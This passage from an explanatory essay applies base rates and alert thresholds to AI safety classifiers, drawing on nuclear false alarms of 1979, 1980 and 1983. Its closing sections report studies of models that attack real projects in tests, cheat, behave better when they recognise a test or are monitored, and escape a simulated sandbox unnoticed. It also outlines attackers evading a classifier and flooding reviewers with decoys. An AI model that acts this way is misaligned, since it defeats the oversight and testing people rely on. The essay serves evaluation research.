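| After the classifier | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| After the second check | 8.6 | 100 | 8% |

One person could now read the list in little more than a day, although the second check has discarded about one dangerous conversation. The improvement depends on the two programs making different mistakes. If both flagged conversations for the same words, the second might keep half of the harmless ones, leaving 5,000. A second check that adds context, like Anthropic's summaries of several flagged conversations, is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

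### What a perfect score on 150 prompts means

The number of false alarms depends heavily on a rate that small tests measure badly. Suppose that a classifier flags none of 150 harmless test prompts. If its true false alarm rate were 2 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score:

0.98^150 ≈ 0.048

As with the eighty-one years without nuclear use, the clean record is consistent with a range of rates, here from zero to about 2 per cent. The upper figure comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of error-free trials (3/150 = 0.02). At 2 per cent, 10 million conversations would produce 200,000 false alarms, twenty times as many as in the example.

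The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test. Real conversations can be quite different, as the NNSA classifier's false alarms over the news showed.

### Where to set the alarm

Whether a one in 1,050 chance justifies acting depends on the action. In the simplest model, acting costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of L if it is. If the probability of harm is p, waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is worthwhile when

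p × L > C, or p > C/L

If having someone read a flagged conversation costs $5, the review is worthwhile when a dangerous conversation would otherwise cause more than about $5,250 of harm. Closing the accounts of 10,000 innocent customers is much harder to justify.

The rule suits evacuation well. Suppose moving a town's residents costs $2 million and would prevent $100 million of harm in a flood. Officials should act whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 2 per cent, even though at that level 49 out of 50 evacuations would prove unnecessary. Evacuations have dangers, such as road accidents, which belong in C, but they don't make a flood more likely.

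Putting nuclear forces on alert can make war more likely, because the other side may take it for preparation for a first strike. The rule then needs another term. If q is the chance that acting on a false alarm starts a war, and W is the loss from that war, acting is worthwhile only when

p × L > C + (1 − p) × q × W

Suppose an alert costs almost nothing and would prevent a tenth of the loss in a real attack. Under the simple rule, the alert would be justified at the faintest suspicion. But if it also had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake, it would be justified only if the probability of an attack were above about 9 per cent. A retaliatory launch with the same benefit would certainly start a war, so its threshold would be about 91 per cent.

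These figures are invented, and in a crisis nobody could estimate p or q with any confidence. They are also likely to rise together, because tension makes a warning more believable and the other side quicker to react.

### The alarm of 9 November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), based on declassified documents, reports that the same picture appeared at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces, and at the Pentagon. A later Archive publication puts the number of missiles at 1,400. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

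Staff checked the screens against the sensors, and satellite data did not confirm an attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the radar sites detected none either, and some people had been sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

Software simulating an attack was running to test NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Many accounts say instead that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

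The date of a famous call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, is also uncertain. He reportedly took the call at 3 a.m. and was a minute away from waking the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive connects this story with the 1979 alarm, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980.

The false data reached several command centres through one computer system but did not affect the radars and satellites, which is a strong argument for keeping sensors separate. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials might have launched bombers, or done worse, if tension had been high or the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

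### Petrov's judgement in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told superiors that it was a false alarm. Ground radars later detected nothing. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm. US-Soviet relations were much worse than in 1979. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

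Petrov apparently reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, though Podvig cautions that the story is a bit more complicated. Much of the story rests on interviews Petrov gave years later.

The Petrov case does not prove that a human in the loop prevents disaster, although people often cite it as proof. A different officer might have passed the alarm on as genuine, and even then the leadership would have had to believe it and decide to fire. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles. That reasoning would have been useless against a forger, who could show 500 as easily as five.

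Neither the 1979 false alarm nor the 1983 one involved AI or an enemy trying to deceive anyone. They are also a biased sample, because if a false alarm had started a nuclear war, few historians might have survived to study it.

### Dangers nobody listed

In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and reported a missile attack. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered an incoming space object as a missile launched from a submarine, according to the National Security Archive. Designers can add such events to a list of known harmless causes after they happen, but the next false alarm may have a cause that isn't on the list.

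Imagining an attack, or describing it in a report, gives no warning unless somebody also works out which signs would precede it and watches for them. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 named imagination as one of four kinds of failure by the US government. Some officials had thought of terrorists using a hijacked aircraft as a weapon, but the CIA's counterterrorism centre had not developed indicators for that method.

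Secrecy also contributed to the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks. By March 2000 the CIA knew that one of the future hijackers had flown to Los Angeles, but his name did not go on a watchlist until August 2001.

An AI company and a nuclear agency could easily repeat this mistake, because each holds information the other needs to apply Bayes' rule. The company knows what its users ask, and the agency may know from intelligence that a group is looking for nuclear material, which raises the base rate. If 100 of the 10 million conversations were dangerous, rather than 10, a conversation that survived both checks would have a 46 per cent chance of being dangerous, not 8 per cent. A reviewer who hadn't seen the intelligence would underestimate the danger, and the agency might never learn that the conversation existed.

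### Attackers who study the alarm

Suppose attackers learned the indicators and avoided them, cutting the detection rate in the example from 95 to 20 per cent. The classifier would catch two dangerous conversations instead of nine or ten, and would still raise 10,000 false alarms. Staff who watched only the total number of flags would see almost no change. They could discover the loss by having a red team regularly try to get past the classifier. Some tampering may be too small for any alarm to catch, as the GenCast study suggested for altered weather data.

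Attackers can also hide a real warning sign among fakes. Suppose reviewers have time to read all 10,000 flagged conversations, nine or ten of which are dangerous, and an attacker uses AI to add 90,000 that are suspicious but harmless. Reviewers choosing at random will then probably see only about one of the dangerous ones.

Podvig recounts that after NORAD's false alarms in June 1980, US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater similarly feared that an adversary might feed stray data into the warning system and cause enough confusion to make it ineffective. Podvig adds that training operators to expect such interference could seriously affect their judgement. An operator who suspects a trick might dismiss a real attack or take a computer fault for the start of one.

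Egypt used a version of this tactic without computers before it attacked Israel in October 1973. It had repeatedly held military exercises near the Suez Canal, so the preparations for the attack looked routine.

### Warnings that people ignore

Israel mobilised some of its forces in the spring of 1973 because it feared an attack, which never came. That October, its leaders did not order a full mobilisation until the morning of the day Egypt and Syria attacked. The earlier false alarm was part of the reason, but Israeli intelligence was also convinced that Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles.

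People do not always stop reacting to warnings after a few false alarms, as the American alarms of 1980 show. NORAD constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, which was normally zero, and a faulty chip began turning some of the zeros into twos. On 28 May, screens at two centres showed thousands of missiles for a few seconds. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody called a conference. On 3 June the fault returned and bomber crews started their engines. By 6 June everyone knew the system was producing errors, and NORAD was even trying to reproduce the fault, yet the crews were ordered to start their engines again.

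Staff kept following the procedure after they had good reason to distrust the screens. This practice protects a country against complacency, but it also let the same error put bombers on alert twice in four days. Podvig suggests that a checklist option for not trusting the equipment might have helped.

Ordinary people have no such checklist. If officials expect an unnecessary evacuation order to make residents ignore the next one, they should include that future harm in C, which raises the threshold for acting.

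### Warnings that arrive too late

The alarm of 3 June 1980 also lasted far too long. A screen at the bomber headquarters showed two missiles at 2.25 a.m. and 200 a few seconds later. By 2.28, NORAD had reported that no sensor had detected an attack. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference at 2.49, an airborne command post took off in the Pacific at 2.51, and the conference did not end until 2.57.

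The episode lasted 32 minutes. A warning system from the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' notice of a missile launched from a submarine near the American coast, so such a missile would have landed well before the episode ended. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for the delay, and thinks AI could make such confusion harder to resolve. If an AI program had produced the display, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the program reached its assessment.

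Delay also changes whether acting is worthwhile, because L includes only the harm that people can still prevent. In the flood example, if an evacuation order came so late that it could prevent only half the harm, L would fall to $50 million and the threshold would rise from 2 to 4 per cent. Once water has cut off the only road out, ordering people to drive away makes no sense even if the flood is certain. Much of the time available to act may pass before anyone makes a decision, as it did in the 92 days after the Medicare breach.

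### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem after a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a test of its hacking ability.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of a similar kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent, and Opus 5.5 never did.

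The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested than Mythos 5, which had considered that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. AISI could not tell how much of the apparent improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. Asking a model directly is no substitute for a realistic test. When questioned separately, Mythos 5 often said that an attack would harm a real person, but it went ahead when it resumed the task.

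In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

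In one experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a program monitored their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards for the experiment.

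Other studies suggest that recognising a test affects models differently. In a tentative forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes adding one line to a task to tell the models that it was part of a behavioural benchmark. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

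Bayes' rule shows what this uncertainty does to a reassuring result. Suppose that a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, that a safe model always passes the test, and that a dangerous one passes only 10 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.02

Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test 80 per cent of the time and then always passes. Overall it passes 82 per cent of the time, and after a pass the chance of danger is

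(0.2 × 0.82) / (0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.17

Passing the test has lowered the estimate only from 20 to 17 per cent. A failure is more informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model's output includes a claim that it is in a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen's results give testers reason not to assume that the model would misbehave at the same rate in real use.

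These experiments mostly concern what models do on their own, and the October study covered only hacking tasks. A nuclear red team could still face the same difficulty, because a model might refuse an expert's question that looks like a test but answer a customer who asks it more naturally. A company could check for this by comparing how often its model refuses such questions in tests and in real conversations.
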